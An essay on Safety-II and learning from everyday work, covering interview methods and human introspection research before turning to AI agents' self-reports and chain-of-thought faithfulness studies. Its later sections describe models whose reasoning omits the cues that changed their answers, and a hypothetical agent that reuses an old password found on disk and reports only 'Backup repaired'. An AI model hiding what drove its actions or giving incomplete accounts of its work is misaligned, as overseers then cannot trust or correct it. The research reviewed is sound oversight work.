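# Learning from Normal Work When AI Systems Do the Work

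## How Safety-II learns from everyday work

Safety-II is an approach to safety management that studies how everyday work succeeds as well as how it fails. The name comes from Erik Hollnagel, a Danish researcher who has worked on safety problems in many industries since the late 1980s. According to Safety+Health's *Safety I and Safety II*, he set out the idea in a 2013 paper, "A Tale of Two Safeties", and in a book the following year. Safety-II belongs to resilience engineering, a field that formed in the 2000s to study how people keep complicated operations going when conditions change. Its main audiences so far have been aviation and health care.

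Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite (2015), in *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper for health care, define the older approach, which they call Safety-I, as the view that safety is a state in which as few things as possible go wrong. Its method is to "find and fix" problems. After an accident, investigators look for whatever failed, such as a device, a procedure or a person, and then remove the cause or put a barrier in front of it. This assumes that investigators can take the system apart into components, and that each component either works or malfunctions. On this view, work ends well because people followed the procedure, and it ends badly because something broke or somebody deviated. Hollnagel (2017), in *Health Care*, calls this idea that good and bad outcomes have separate origins the "hypothesis of different causes", and he rejects it.

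Safety-II defines safety as the ability to succeed under varying conditions, so that as many things as possible go right. It holds that success and failure come from the same everyday adjustments to work. No procedure can specify work completely, because patients, staffing, equipment and deadlines vary from day to day, so people adjust what they do. They make up for missing time, materials or information, set up the conditions that the next step needs, and avoid situations that they know to be trouble. These adjustments are approximate because people make them with limited time and knowledge. They are usually good enough, but occasionally several combine in a way that nobody foresaw, and someone gets hurt although no single part of the system failed.

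The work instructions in an emergency department assume enough capacity to meet demand, and on many days that assumption is false. *The problem with making Safety-II work in healthcare* (Verhagen, de Vos and colleagues, 2022) describes how clinicians cope by ordering tests early, switching between patients while they wait for results, deciding who can wait, and borrowing space in an assessment unit. These habits keep the department running on an ordinary day, but during a peak they can use up its remaining spare capacity or clash with what the wards are doing to protect their own beds.

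### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Two terms are central to the method. Work-as-imagined is work as procedures and managers describe it, and work-as-done is work as people carry it out. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Erik Hollnagel, PhD* (2019), an interview with the physician Robert Wachter, Hollnagel gave the example of nurses in some Australian studies who had to take a trolley with their equipment and computer everywhere they went. They could not take it into the rooms of patients in sterile conditions, so they found workarounds. He added that the regulations sometimes contradict each other.

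He did not describe the workarounds, so this example is hypothetical. A nurse reads the medication record on the trolley in the corridor, copies the drug and dose onto a slip of paper, and carries the slip and the medicine into the room. In work-as-imagined she checks the medicine against the computer at the bedside, but in work-as-done she checks it against her own handwriting. She isn't careless, but she isn't exactly following the rule. A manager who never leaves the office will believe that she checks the computer at the bedside every time.

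Hollnagel advises watching people work and talking with them about the work itself, not about what has gone wrong. In a Swedish pilot study, staff met briefly every day for such conversations, which they structured and recorded in a set way. How to conduct these conversations and how far to trust them is a separate subject. A conversation with the nurse might reveal that the two rules contradict each other, and the hospital might then put a screen inside the room. A compliance audit would more likely lead to a reminder to use the trolley.

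Some adjustments protect patients without anyone in charge knowing. Verhagen and colleagues retell an anecdote about an experienced secretary who kept a personal checklist for patients on blood-thinning drugs before surgery, although this was not formally her task. When a treatment plan departed from usual practice, she called the physician to ask whether this was deliberate. If a reorganization moved her elsewhere, it would remove a safety check that is not in any procedure.

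### Why incidents alone mislead

Suppose the nurse's hospital delivers medicine to isolation rooms 10,000 times in a year. Fifty deliveries go wrong, and in 40 of those the nurse had worked from a slip. A safety committee that sees only the 50 incident reports will find a slip in 80% of them and will be tempted to forbid slips. The table gives invented figures for three hospitals, all with these same incident counts.

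| Hospital | Deliveries with a slip | Errors among them | Deliveries without a slip | Errors among them | Error rate with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 10 | 0.50% / 0.50% |
| B | 9,000 | 40 | 1,000 | 10 | 0.44% / 1.00% |
| C | 5,000 | 40 | 5,000 | 10 | 0.80% / 0.20% |

In hospital A the slip makes no difference. Nurses use it in 80% of all deliveries, so it appears in 80% of the errors. In hospital B the nurses who work without a slip make mistakes more than twice as often, perhaps because they rely on memory. If those rates held, a ban would double the errors from 50 to 100. Only in hospital C would the committee be right. The incident reports are identical in all three hospitals. They differ in the number of successful deliveries with and without the slip, which nobody records.

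Lorin Hochstein, a software engineer, made the same point about incident reviews in *The normal work of creating reliability*, an April 2026 post on his blog, Surfing Complexity. He compared the reviews to studying the habits of lottery winners to work out how to win. The winners do have habits in common, but a much larger number of losers share those habits.

Full counts would not settle the matter either. Nurses may use the slip mainly on busy nights, when errors are more likely anyway. To separate the effect of the slip from that of a busy night, someone has to learn when nurses use the slip, what they copy onto it and what they do if the dose looks odd. Safety-II therefore focuses on understanding the work, and counting plays a minor part.

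Most organizations study failures rather than everyday work. Hollnagel and colleagues illustrate the imbalance with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, where the one failure gets investigators, databases and conferences while the other 9,999 events get almost no attention. The failure rate is higher in hospitals, from a few percent up to 10 percent of patients depending on the method of counting. Aviation, by contrast, has few accidents left to study. According to EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II* (2022), an edition of the white paper for European air traffic managers, 2012 was the industry's safest year on record. Steven Shorrock, who edits EUROCONTROL's safety magazine, estimated in EUROCONTROL's *Learning from Everyday Work* (2020) that safety specialists spend around 90% of their working hours on unwanted outcomes. His estimate is an impression from his contacts in many countries,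 and he cited no survey.

In the same issue Hollnagel argued that learning has three requirements, and that accidents meet none of them well. There must be occasions to learn from, but accidents are rare. The occasions must be similar enough for a lesson to carry over, but the worse an accident is, the less it tends to resemble others. And it must be possible to check that the lesson was learned, which after an accident means waiting for something similar to happen again. Everyday work is frequent and repetitive, and changes to it soon have visible effects. Hollnagel added that learning from everyday work is possible only if acceptable and unacceptable outcomes arise in basically the same way. If accidents had special causes that never appeared in normal work, watching normal work would not reveal them. The case for Safety-II depends heavily on this condition, and critics of Safety-II have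 challenged it.

### Objections and replies

There is little evidence that Safety-II prevents harm. In *The Emperor has no clothes*, Cooper (2020) examined it together with two related schools, Human and Organizational Performance and Safety Differently. He found no peer-reviewed evidence that their propositions are valid or that they reduce incidents and injuries. He also complained that they have no practical methods of their own and fall back on Safety-I techniques when there is a problem to solve. Cooper called his article a position paper, and his criticism covers all three schools rather than Safety-II alone. Still, more sympathetic readers agree with much of it. Verhagen and colleagues, who think Safety-II has real value for hospitals, also describe studies that develop, test and evaluate an intervention as scarce.

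Cooper's complaint about methods is partly wrong, because Safety-II has one of its own, Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst using it maps the functions that a piece of work depends on, how each varies, and how the variations can combine. But Verhagen and colleagues report that researchers using FRAM often struggle to show that the work they mapped improved. The method gives little guidance on how to use the description to change the work. Its handbook suggests that one "dampen" variability that is getting out of control, and the familiar ways to do that are the rules and barriers of Safety-I.

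When Wachter asked how a stretched hospital could justify the time Safety-II takes, Hollnagel replied that the return comes in the longer term and that nobody can measure it in two weeks or two months. Asked for a case of real improvement, he described the trolley studies but gave no figure. Verhagen and colleagues say it seems paradoxical to judge Safety-II by counting adverse events, and they propose assessing an organization's abilities instead, roughly as teachers assess competence. That seems too generous to Safety-II. If understanding everyday work makes care safer, fewer patients should eventually come to harm, and a large enough study ought to be able to detect the difference.

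Hospitals also find the approach hard to use. They already struggle to investigate their adverse events, which regulators expect them to concentrate on, and everyday work adds a practically endless number of cases. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that hospitals broaden the reviews they already do. An investigation of an infusion error can also examine how staff normally run infusions and what was ordinary about the case. Surgeons' regular meetings on deaths and complications can discuss patients who recovered as expected. These changes are modest, and incidents would still determine most of the topics.

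The most thorough criticism comes from Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT who published the 2006 book *Resilience Engineering* with Hollnagel and David Woods. In *Safety III*, Leveson (2020) objected that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026) adds that engineers look for hazards and design them out before anyone gets hurt, and that hospitals sterilize instruments without waiting for an outbreak. Her history seems largely right, and Verhagen and colleagues grant that the Safety-I label lumps together quite different schools. But her criticism weakens the label more than the proposal. Hollnagel and colleagues present the two views as complementary and expect familiar methods to be enough for most adverse events, which are relatively simple. Even if Leveson is right about safety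 engineering, hospitals may still know too little about the nurse's slip.

Leveson also finds "go right" too vague to use. A chemical plant can meet its daily quota, which counts as going right, while polluting its surroundings. This is a real weakness in Safety-II, because an outcome that looks acceptable to the people who count it may not be acceptable to everyone. Researchers can fix this by naming the hazard beforehand, as Leveson does, and then studying how people ordinarily avoid it. For example, they could study how nurses avoid giving a patient the wrong drug.

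Leveson has a more fundamental objection to learning from success. People skip a step to save time, nothing happens, and they conclude that the step was unnecessary. Operators used the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, successfully hundreds of times before a design flaw, combined with changes in how they worked, caused it to massively overdose a patient. Leveson infers that people mostly discover the limits of safe operation by crossing them, and that a run of good outcomes therefore mainly makes them more confident. Safety-II has a partial reply. Hollnagel and colleagues warn against the same complacency and ask organizations to "remain sensitive to the possibility of failure", and studying how a delivery succeeded is different from concluding that it was safe because it succeeded. But people observing the Therac-25 in use could have understood the operators' habits perfectly and still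 missed the flaw, unless they also knew how the machine worked.

Leveson says she cannot see what Hollnagel could mean by saying that things "happen in the same way" whatever the outcome. Drivers stop in time because they press the brake, and collide because they do not. An investigator already knows why brakes usually work and needs to know what differed this time. But one of her own cases fits Hollnagel's claim rather well. A nurse did not give a patient a required drug before an operation. The nurse had never given it in similar cases, and no harm had resulted. This time the surgical procedure was new and needed the drug, but nobody had told the nurse, the handoff between physician and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who should give it. The nurse did the same thing as before, but the circumstances had changed. An investigator who knew the normal practice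 would have understood the event quickly, as Hollnagel argues, but the earlier successes gave no warning, as Leveson argues.

The quarrel over terms reflects a disagreement about adjustment itself. Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design?* (2020), which Hochstein wrote while attending one of Leveson's workshops, summarizes it fairly. Leveson thinks that a system that depends on people adapting is dangerous, and that its design engineers have not done their job. Resilience engineers think such dependence is inevitable because complex systems are messy. In her 2026 paper, Leveson allows that people stay in systems because they can handle the unexpected, and asks designers to give them the information and freedom to do so. Both sides therefore expect people to adjust, but they differ on whether to treat an adjustment as a resource or as evidence of a gap in the design. Either way, someone has to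 find out what adjustments people make.

### From practitioners to agents

Hochstein does not know of a reliability organization at any technology company that takes a Safety-II approach and spends time on what happens when nothing seems to be happening, even though much of the work at software firms runs through systems that keep logs. This is one well-connected engineer's observation, not a survey finding, and he allows that some may exist and not write about it. He writes that even the people in software who share Hollnagel's outlook mostly try to get more out of incident reviews. Incidents attract attention, and managers turn to other things when every indicator is green. Everyday work is also hard to observe, because engineers do most of it alone at a computer, and chat channels and video calls capture only part of it. Hochstein suspects that interviews are the best source available.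 A reader of the post added that successful work in software leaves nothing behind, since an engineer who notices a fault in the afternoon and fixes it before it wakes a colleague that night writes no report.

AI agents now do some of this work. An agent is an AI model that a surrounding program runs in a loop, so that the model can use tools, see the results and continue. A run begins with an instruction from a person, such as to find out why the nightly backup fails and fix it. The program passes the instruction to the model along with a list of available tools. The model typically writes some reasoning text, in which it works through the problem, and then a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command, open a file or search a database. The program, not the model, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes again. This loop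 can repeat a few times or many hundreds of times. When the model writes a message without a tool call, the run normally ends, and that message is the self-report, the agent's account of what it did and what resulted. The program usually also keeps a trace, a record of the inputs, calls, results and text.

Suppose that the backup failed because a password had expired. The model's next call searches the disk and finds an older password in a forgotten configuration file, the call after that uses it, and the backup completes. The self-report reads "Backup repaired". This is an adjustment in Hollnagel's sense, a way around a missing resource, and by the usual measure the run went well. The engineer who wrote the instruction may have expected something else, such as a request for a new password. A ward manager who wonders about the slip can ask the nurse. Hochstein thinks interviews are the most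 promising method for software, but no engineer chose the old password, so it is not obvious who or what to ask about the adjustment.

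## What a practitioner's account is evidence of

When a nurse works around a rule, the ward manager at least knows whom to ask. Safety specialists have developed careful ways of asking, and psychologists have tested how far to trust the answers. The answers proved less reliable than most managers would expect, but interviews are still useful.

### Asking about ordinary work

Hollnagel's approach relies mainly on interviews. *Finding What Goes Right*, a guide on the website for his analysis method, FRAM, treats observation as a secondary source. The interviewer prepares by reading the rules and the event statistics, and by finding out how often staff, equipment and procedures change. They then walk through the workplace and, if possible, hold the interview there, because a visitor may notice things that the staff no longer see.

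The guide suggests about fifteen prompts about how people do the work. What starts the activity? Do you ever adjust it to the situation, and how do you decide what to do? What do you do when you are short of time, when information is missing, or when you cannot reach someone? What do you often have to put up with? What do you all take for granted? The last question is hard to answer because people rarely notice what they take for granted. It may help to interview two people together, since they often discover that they do the same job quite differently. For example, one nurse might write the patient's name on the slip she carries into an isolation room while another writes only the room number, and neither would think to mention it until she heard the other.

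Rosness, Haavik and Tinmannsvik (2016) give "we followed the procedures" as an example of a true answer that teaches nothing. Their guide, *What Do You Do When You Build Safety?*, is based on research in the Norwegian petroleum industry. They also share Leveson's worry that people mistake luck for safety. On the day of the Deepwater Horizon disaster, managers were visiting the rig to celebrate its injury record. An interviewer who wants to learn from a success therefore has to ask how much margin there was and what would have stopped an error if somebody had made one.

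### Going through one event

Asking people what they usually do produces general descriptions. The critical decision method instead starts from a single event. The psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues developed it in the 1980s while studying fire commanders. *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making* (Klein and MacGregor, 1988), a report for the US Army, describes how it works.

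The interviewer and the practitioner first choose an event together. Klein's team looked for recent cases, usually from the previous three months, in which someone with less experience might have failed. A researcher of normal work would choose something less dramatic, such as a delivery of medicine that ended well but required some thought. The practitioner then tells the story from beginning to end, and the interviewer hardly interrupts, so as to come across as a listener rather than an interrogator.

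Next they build a timeline together. *Critical Incident Technique*, a guide from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) to the older method Klein started from, recommends recording physical events along with what the person thought and perceived. An invented timeline for the nurse from the first section might look like this.

| Time | What happened | What she noticed or thought |
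|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Reads the record on the trolley, writes "50 mg" on a slip, takes five ampoules of 10 mg | Two more patients are waiting |
| 02:14 | Puts on gown and gloves, enters the room | Expects a routine delivery |
| 02:16 | Stops at the bedside | Has never brought five ampoules of this drug to anyone |
| 02:17 | Calls through the door to a colleague, who reads out the dose: 5 mg | Is glad not to have to change her gown |
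| 02:19 | Gives half an ampoule | Nothing special |

The interviewer then goes back over the decision points, where the nurse, or another nurse in her place, could have acted differently. The interviewer asks what she saw that made her stop, what she was trying to achieve, what information she lacked, and whether the situation reminded her of an earlier one. One of Klein's fire commanders had ordered a crowd to move back because he remembered an earlier fire in which a billboard crashed into the street after its supports burned away. A bystander could not have seen that reason.

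The "what if" questions come last, such as "What would a nurse in her first month have done?" or "What if nobody had been in the corridor?" The nurse might reply that she would have taken off the gown and checked, or, after some hesitation, that on a full night she would have trusted the slip. A hospital would want to know that, and no record of the successful delivery contains it.

Klein and MacGregor found that the method produced useful results in several occupations. They interviewed paramedics to collect the signs that paramedics used to recognize heart attack victims, sometimes before the standard symptoms appeared, and the list became the basis for a training video. Experienced commanders mostly recognized a situation as typical and took the first course of action that seemed workable, without comparing options. The signs behind these quick recognitions were the hardest to obtain with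 this method, and commanders could describe them more easily when they had had time to deliberate.

### Watching as well as asking

Observation can show some of what a practitioner's account leaves out. *The importance of understanding work-as-done* (Thompson, Shapiro and Ponton, 2023) repeats other researchers' distinction between interviews, which give access to what people think, experience and believe, and observation, which gives access to what they do. An employee may report her day as a list of completed tasks, but someone who watched her would also see how she dealt with competing demands and how this varied from day to day. Safety specialists use the term work-as-disclosed for what people tell others about their work.

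Practitioners also cannot report effects they never see. Thompson and colleagues describe a worker whose adaptation to a shortage keeps them efficient but puts more pressure on people further along in the process. The nurse who calls through the door interrupts a colleague, and only someone in the corridor would know what that colleague was doing at the time.

Observation has gaps too. An observer at 02:16 would see a nurse stop and call out, but could not tell whether she doubted the dose or had forgotten something. On most other nights, an observer would see no unusual dose. Rosness and colleagues add that when work flows smoothly, it is quite hard to pick out the actions that keep it safe. It makes sense to use both observation and interviews, and to let each guide the other. The observer sees something that the procedure does not mention, the interviewer asks about it, and the answer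 suggests what to look for on the next shift.

### How people get their own reasons wrong

All this assumes that the nurse knows why she stopped. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the best-known attack on that assumption. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one, but nobody named its position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, virtually everyone denied it.

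In another experiment, 81 students memorized word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind, where the expected answer was Tide. Across eight such pairs, learning the relevant pair doubled the average chance of the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but almost none mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. Only the comparison with students who had not learned the pair revealed the influence.

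Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, as an outsider would, rather than by looking back at what went on in their minds. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this with a file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. They varied five details, including whether she was attractive, had excellent grades or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed how such details would influence someone. The table compares the answers using correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

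| Quality rated | Participants' reports and the real influence | Participants' reports and outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Likeability | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were right about intelligence, where everyone knows that grades ought to count, but the outsiders were just as accurate (0.98). On the other three judgments, participants were hardly better than chance but still agreed with the outsiders. Nisbett and Wilson therefore propose that a correct report demonstrates awareness only if it is more accurate than the guess of someone who knows the general situation.

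Experiments on choice blindness go further, because the participants explained choices they had not made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues in Sweden showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked them to pick the more attractive one, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of fifteen rounds, the researchers used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead. Participants noticed 13% of these swaps on the spot, or about a quarter if suspicions that came up later are included. Otherwise they gave reasons for the supposed choice, and some cited features that only the wrong face had. These explanations were about as specific, emotional and confident as those for real choices, so a listener could not have told them apart.

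It is unclear how much of this applies to a nurse. Nisbett and Wilson say they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although they add that their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. They also grant that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. Critics objected to the statistics of the job-applicant study, and their reanalysis found signs that participants had some access to their reasons. The study's correlations are between group averages for five details, and averaging can hide individuals who knew what had swayed them. Choosing among identical stockings is also an unusual case, because there was no good reason to prefer one.

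The core of the finding holds despite these objections, but it concerns statements about causes. The shoppers knew which stockings they had picked and where they lay, and the students remembered the word pairs, but both groups were wrong about the causes. Likewise, the nurse's statement that she had five ampoules in her hand is better evidence than her statement that this was why she stopped.

### When reports are reliable

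Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, tried to predict which reports would be accurate. They argue that people can report what they attended to, because it passed through short-term memory, which holds the few things a person has in mind at a given moment. People asked about something they never attended to have to infer an answer, and Ericsson and Simon attribute the errors in the earlier research to such questions.

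Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head can report having reached 315 on the way, because they had to keep that number in mind, but someone who adds 3 and 4 can report only the answer. With practice, the steps of more and more tasks become automatic, so the person gets faster but no longer has intermediate results to describe. This fits what Klein and MacGregor found with the fire commanders. It also makes it harder to learn from the most skilled people, since they may be able to describe less of what they do.

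In a 2014 study, Maura Sullivan and her colleagues in Los Angeles filmed three expert surgeons teaching an emergency procedure for opening a patient's airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of the steps compiled from interviews with surgeons. On average, the three left out 71% of the items of clinical knowledge, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. Later, in structured interviews, they named 44% of the steps unprompted and 66% after prompting. The sample is small, but the figures may well understate how much the surgeons left out, because the list would lack any step that none of the surgeons interviewed for it could put into words.

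Ericsson and Simon's model also implies that the best time to interview people is during the task or immediately after it, since people forget and then fill in what seems likely. It also implies that questions should be about a particular occasion, because a general question such as "How do you do these tasks?" invites people to describe how one ought to do them. On this view, the general prompts in the FRAM guide are good for finding topics, and Klein's method is better for finding out what happened.

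Answers to "what if" questions are weaker evidence. Ericsson and Simon distinguish answers about imagined situations from memories, because there is nothing to remember. The nurse who says she would have trusted the slip on a full night is predicting her own behavior. She may know herself well, but the hospital should still check her answer.

### Why interviews are still worth the time

An interviewer can learn more by asking again. The surgeons named half again as many steps when prompted, and much of Klein's method consists of going over the same few minutes several times from different angles. But prompts can also suggest answers. Ericsson and Simon compare three ways of learning that a person solved a problem by way of an intermediate goal, X. The strongest evidence is the person mentioning X while telling the story. The next strongest is the person answering "yes, X" when asked whether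 they used any such goals. The weakest is a "yes" to the question "Did you use X?", since anyone can say yes without remembering anything. This is a good reason for Klein's rule of hearing the whole story before asking about any part of it.

There are usually colleagues to ask as well. The nurse who read out the dose remembers being interrupted, and perhaps that it was the third time that night. Colleagues who share the same ideas about how the work goes can all make the same mistake, as the outsiders in the job-applicant study did. Their accounts of what they saw are more useful than their explanations of why it happened.

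Being interviewed also changes the practitioner. Ericsson and Simon treat this as a hazard in the laboratory, where participants may learn from a question which part of the task matters and do it differently next time. On a ward, this change is partly the purpose of the interview. After explaining about the ampoules, the nurse may start counting them deliberately and tell the next trainee to do so. Klein and MacGregor noticed a similar change in the people they studied, who tended to be suspicious at first and proud later. Some people they had not planned to interview came forward because they wanted a record of what they knew. The hospital therefore gains both a transcript and an employee who understands her work a little better and will still be there next month.

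### Four questions for any account

Research on human reports suggests four questions to ask about anyone's explanation of how they did a piece of work, and none depends on whether the person is honest.

*Did what produced the action also produce the account?* According to Ericsson and Simon, a good report comes from a person's memory of what they had in mind while acting. The shoppers' reports came from general ideas about stockings. One practical test is whether someone who knows the ward but missed the event would have given the same explanation. Anyone could have said "I always double-check", but only someone paying attention at the bedside could have said "I had five ampoules in my hand". An account can fail this test and still be true, as the ratings of intelligence were, but then it adds nothing to what an outsider could have guessed. The test is harder to apply to an AI model because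 it was trained on a great many plausible explanations.

A practitioner's account can be tested by checking whether it predicts other cases. If the nurse stops when the number of ampoules looks wrong, she should catch tenfold errors with drugs that come in ampoules and miss them with drugs that come in a single large bottle. The hospital can look for that pattern in its past errors or set up both situations in a training room. If she catches both kinds, something else is protecting her patients. If she catches only the first, the hospital has found a gap that a successful delivery would not have revealed. An explanation that fits any outcome, such as "I was careful", cannot be tested this way.

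*Can it be checked against something the worker did not write?* The nurse wrote the slip herself, so it shows only that she is consistent. If the medicine cupboard counts what staff take out and put back, a count of five ampoules taken and four returned would confirm much of her story, as would the colleague in the corridor. But such evidence rarely settles why something happened. The count would be the same whether she noticed the ampoules or reread the slip and only later decided that the ampoules had tipped her off. To separate causes, researchers need comparisons, such as the one with students who had never learned the word pairs.

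Much of the value of a practitioner's account is in the conditions it mentions that nobody asked about, because an interviewer can ask only about what they already suspect. Such a remark can help the hospital decide what to check, even if it turns out to be wrong. Silence about a condition, however, is poor evidence that it did not matter, since Nisbett and Wilson expect people to overlook the setting in which they acted and the things that failed to happen. Suppose an interviewer comes to ask the nurse about slips. While describing the ampoules, the nurse adds that the screen on the trolley shows the dose as "5.0", and that the point is easy to miss at two in the morning. The hospital can now change the way the screen displays a dose.

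## What a model's explanation of itself is evidence of

The engineer whose agent repaired the backup with an old password can look for an explanation in two places. Before searching the disk, the agent may have written reasoning such as "The login fails because the password expired. An older configuration file may hold one that still works." After the run, the engineer can ask "Why did you use that password?" and get a fluent reply. The two texts may say the same thing, but they are evidence of different things because the agent produced them in different ways.

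### Before the action and after it

A language model writes text in small pieces, and each piece depends on all the text before it. Reasoning text that comes before a tool call can therefore help cause the call. The instruction, the files and the habits the model learned in training also affect the call, and the reasoning text may not mention any of them.

An explanation given on request comes too late to affect the action. The program adds the engineer's question to the record of the run, and the model reads the record and writes a reply. Unlike the nurse, who remembers things about her night that nobody wrote down, the model has no memory of the run apart from the record. If the program has dropped the reasoning text to save space, or if a newer model now answers the engineer's questions, the reply depends on even less of what led to the action.

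*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) retells a case in which such a reply was wrong. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced the internal computations Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. The model combined exact calculation with something like a lookup table for sums of roughly that size. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, it gave a reason anyone would expect, as the students who named Tide did. It described adding the digits and carrying the one.

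Barez and colleagues also set out conditions for a faithful explanation. In their example, a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with short sides of 5 and 12 cm. It writes that the long side is 13 cm, adds the three lengths and answers 30 cm. For this text to be faithful, each step must matter, so that changing a step would change the answer. The answer must also come from the steps. If someone had slipped the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" into the question, and the model had silently copied 32 from it, the steps would not explain the answer. The text must include every factor that made a real difference, though not every internal computation. Finally, the steps should be logically sound, but the paper applies this condition less strictly because a model can reason badly and describe its bad reasoning faithfully.

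### The hint test

Nobody can look up the true reason for a model's answer, so researchers plant one. They give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B. Then they ask the same question with a cue added, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model now answers C, the cue presumably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning text mentions it. They ignore questions where the cue did not change the answer. Nisbett and Wilson used the same logic when they compared students who had learned the word pair "ocean–moon" with students who had not.

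In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of cue, including an expert's opinion, a visual pattern and information that the model should not have had. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives their main figures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the answers that followed one, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. The reasoning texts that left out the cue tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so length and detail are not evidence that a text is complete. When reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards good results, taught models to exploit cues more often, they still mentioned the cues less than 2% of the time.

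Both of those models are now old. Young applied the same six cues to 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. The rates of mention ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Some newer models mention the cues much more often than the two from 2025, but the exact figures deserve little weight because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

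In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young compared the reasoning text with the answer that the user sees in 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint. Words that referred to the hint appeared only in the reasoning text in 55.4% of cases, in both places in 32.4%, only in the answer in 0.5%, and in neither in 11.8%. The measure is crude, since the word "professor" in the reasoning text counts as a mention even if the text does not say that the professor's opinion decided anything. But the gap is wide enough to show that an engineer who reads only the answer will miss most of what the reasoning text contains about such influences.

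Safety-II requires knowing what helped as well as what misled, and one result suggests that models may mention helpful influences less often than misleading ones. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles with hints. The model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The experiment covered only one model and one kind of task, but if the pattern is general, reasoning text would be better for studying failures than successes.

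### Cues that arrive through a tool

An agent gets much of its information from files, search results and messages, but most hint tests put the cue in the user's question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Arrive*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) varied the cue's location and form. A user might ask about a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees, for example, while a cue indicates the user's political leaning. The researchers put the cue either in the user's message or in the result of a tool call. They wrote it either as a plain summary or as raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. They then counted how often, when an answer fitted the preference, the reasoning text recorded a decision to fit it.

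All 15 open-weight models recorded the decision less often when the cue came through a tool, even though its wording was identical. They also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference from raw material. When the cue came through a tool, the rate fell by 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 and by 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably raise the rate.

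The backup agent got the old password the same way, as a line in a raw file that a tool returned. The comparison is not exact, because the researchers wrote the tool call themselves and the models only continued from its result. The study is also about opinions, not technical work. Still, the study gives the engineer a reason to doubt that the agent's reasoning text will mention whatever on the disk tipped its decision.

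Newer models may not be easier to follow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the reasoning text of its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had become less suitable for monitoring.

### Unfaithful or merely incomplete

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test confuses incomplete explanations with false ones. Any explanation in words leaves things out, so a text that doesn't mention the professor may still be a short account of the real reasoning. They first repeated the usual test on three small models, and it classed at least 80% of the reasoning texts as unfaithful. They then replaced those texts with three dots. In many settings the answer changed in more than 20% of cases, and in one setting it changed in 60%, so some of the texts classed as unfaithful had affected the answer.

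The models also answered each question many times. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 reasoning texts mentioned him rose to nearly 90% for one model, but to less than 50% for the other two. When the cue was a line of hidden data or a visual mark, extra attempts made little difference. The models seem able to describe only some of the influences on their answers.

The objection is a good one, and Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem. But it is less reassuring for someone studying normal work, who wants to know which conditions mattered. If the text omits a condition, the reader can't learn about it from the text, whether the text is unfaithful or only brief. Extra attempts also differ somewhat from asking the nurse again, because each one is a new performance of the task. A mention of the professor in the twelfth attempt does not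 prove that he influenced the first.

### When reasoning text does any work

Reasoning text can also be decorative, meaning the model would have given the same answer whatever the text contained. Jia and Mu (2026) tested for this in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, using questions that Gemma 2, a small Google model, had answered correctly. They altered one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. If the model then reached a wrong answer, the written steps were probably guiding it.

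| Test | Correct before tampering | Wrong after tampering |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning puzzles | 57.9% | 40.9% |

On school mathematics, the model usually still reached the right answer after its written steps had been altered. The harder the task was for the model, the more its answer depended on those steps. The three tests did not all use the same kinds of tampering, so Jia and Mu also made the same kind of change, altering a number, in both easy and hard arithmetic problems. This produced wrong answers about 16 times as often in the hard problems. A second small model showed the same trend. In a third, which had been specially trained in reasoning, errors spread much less.

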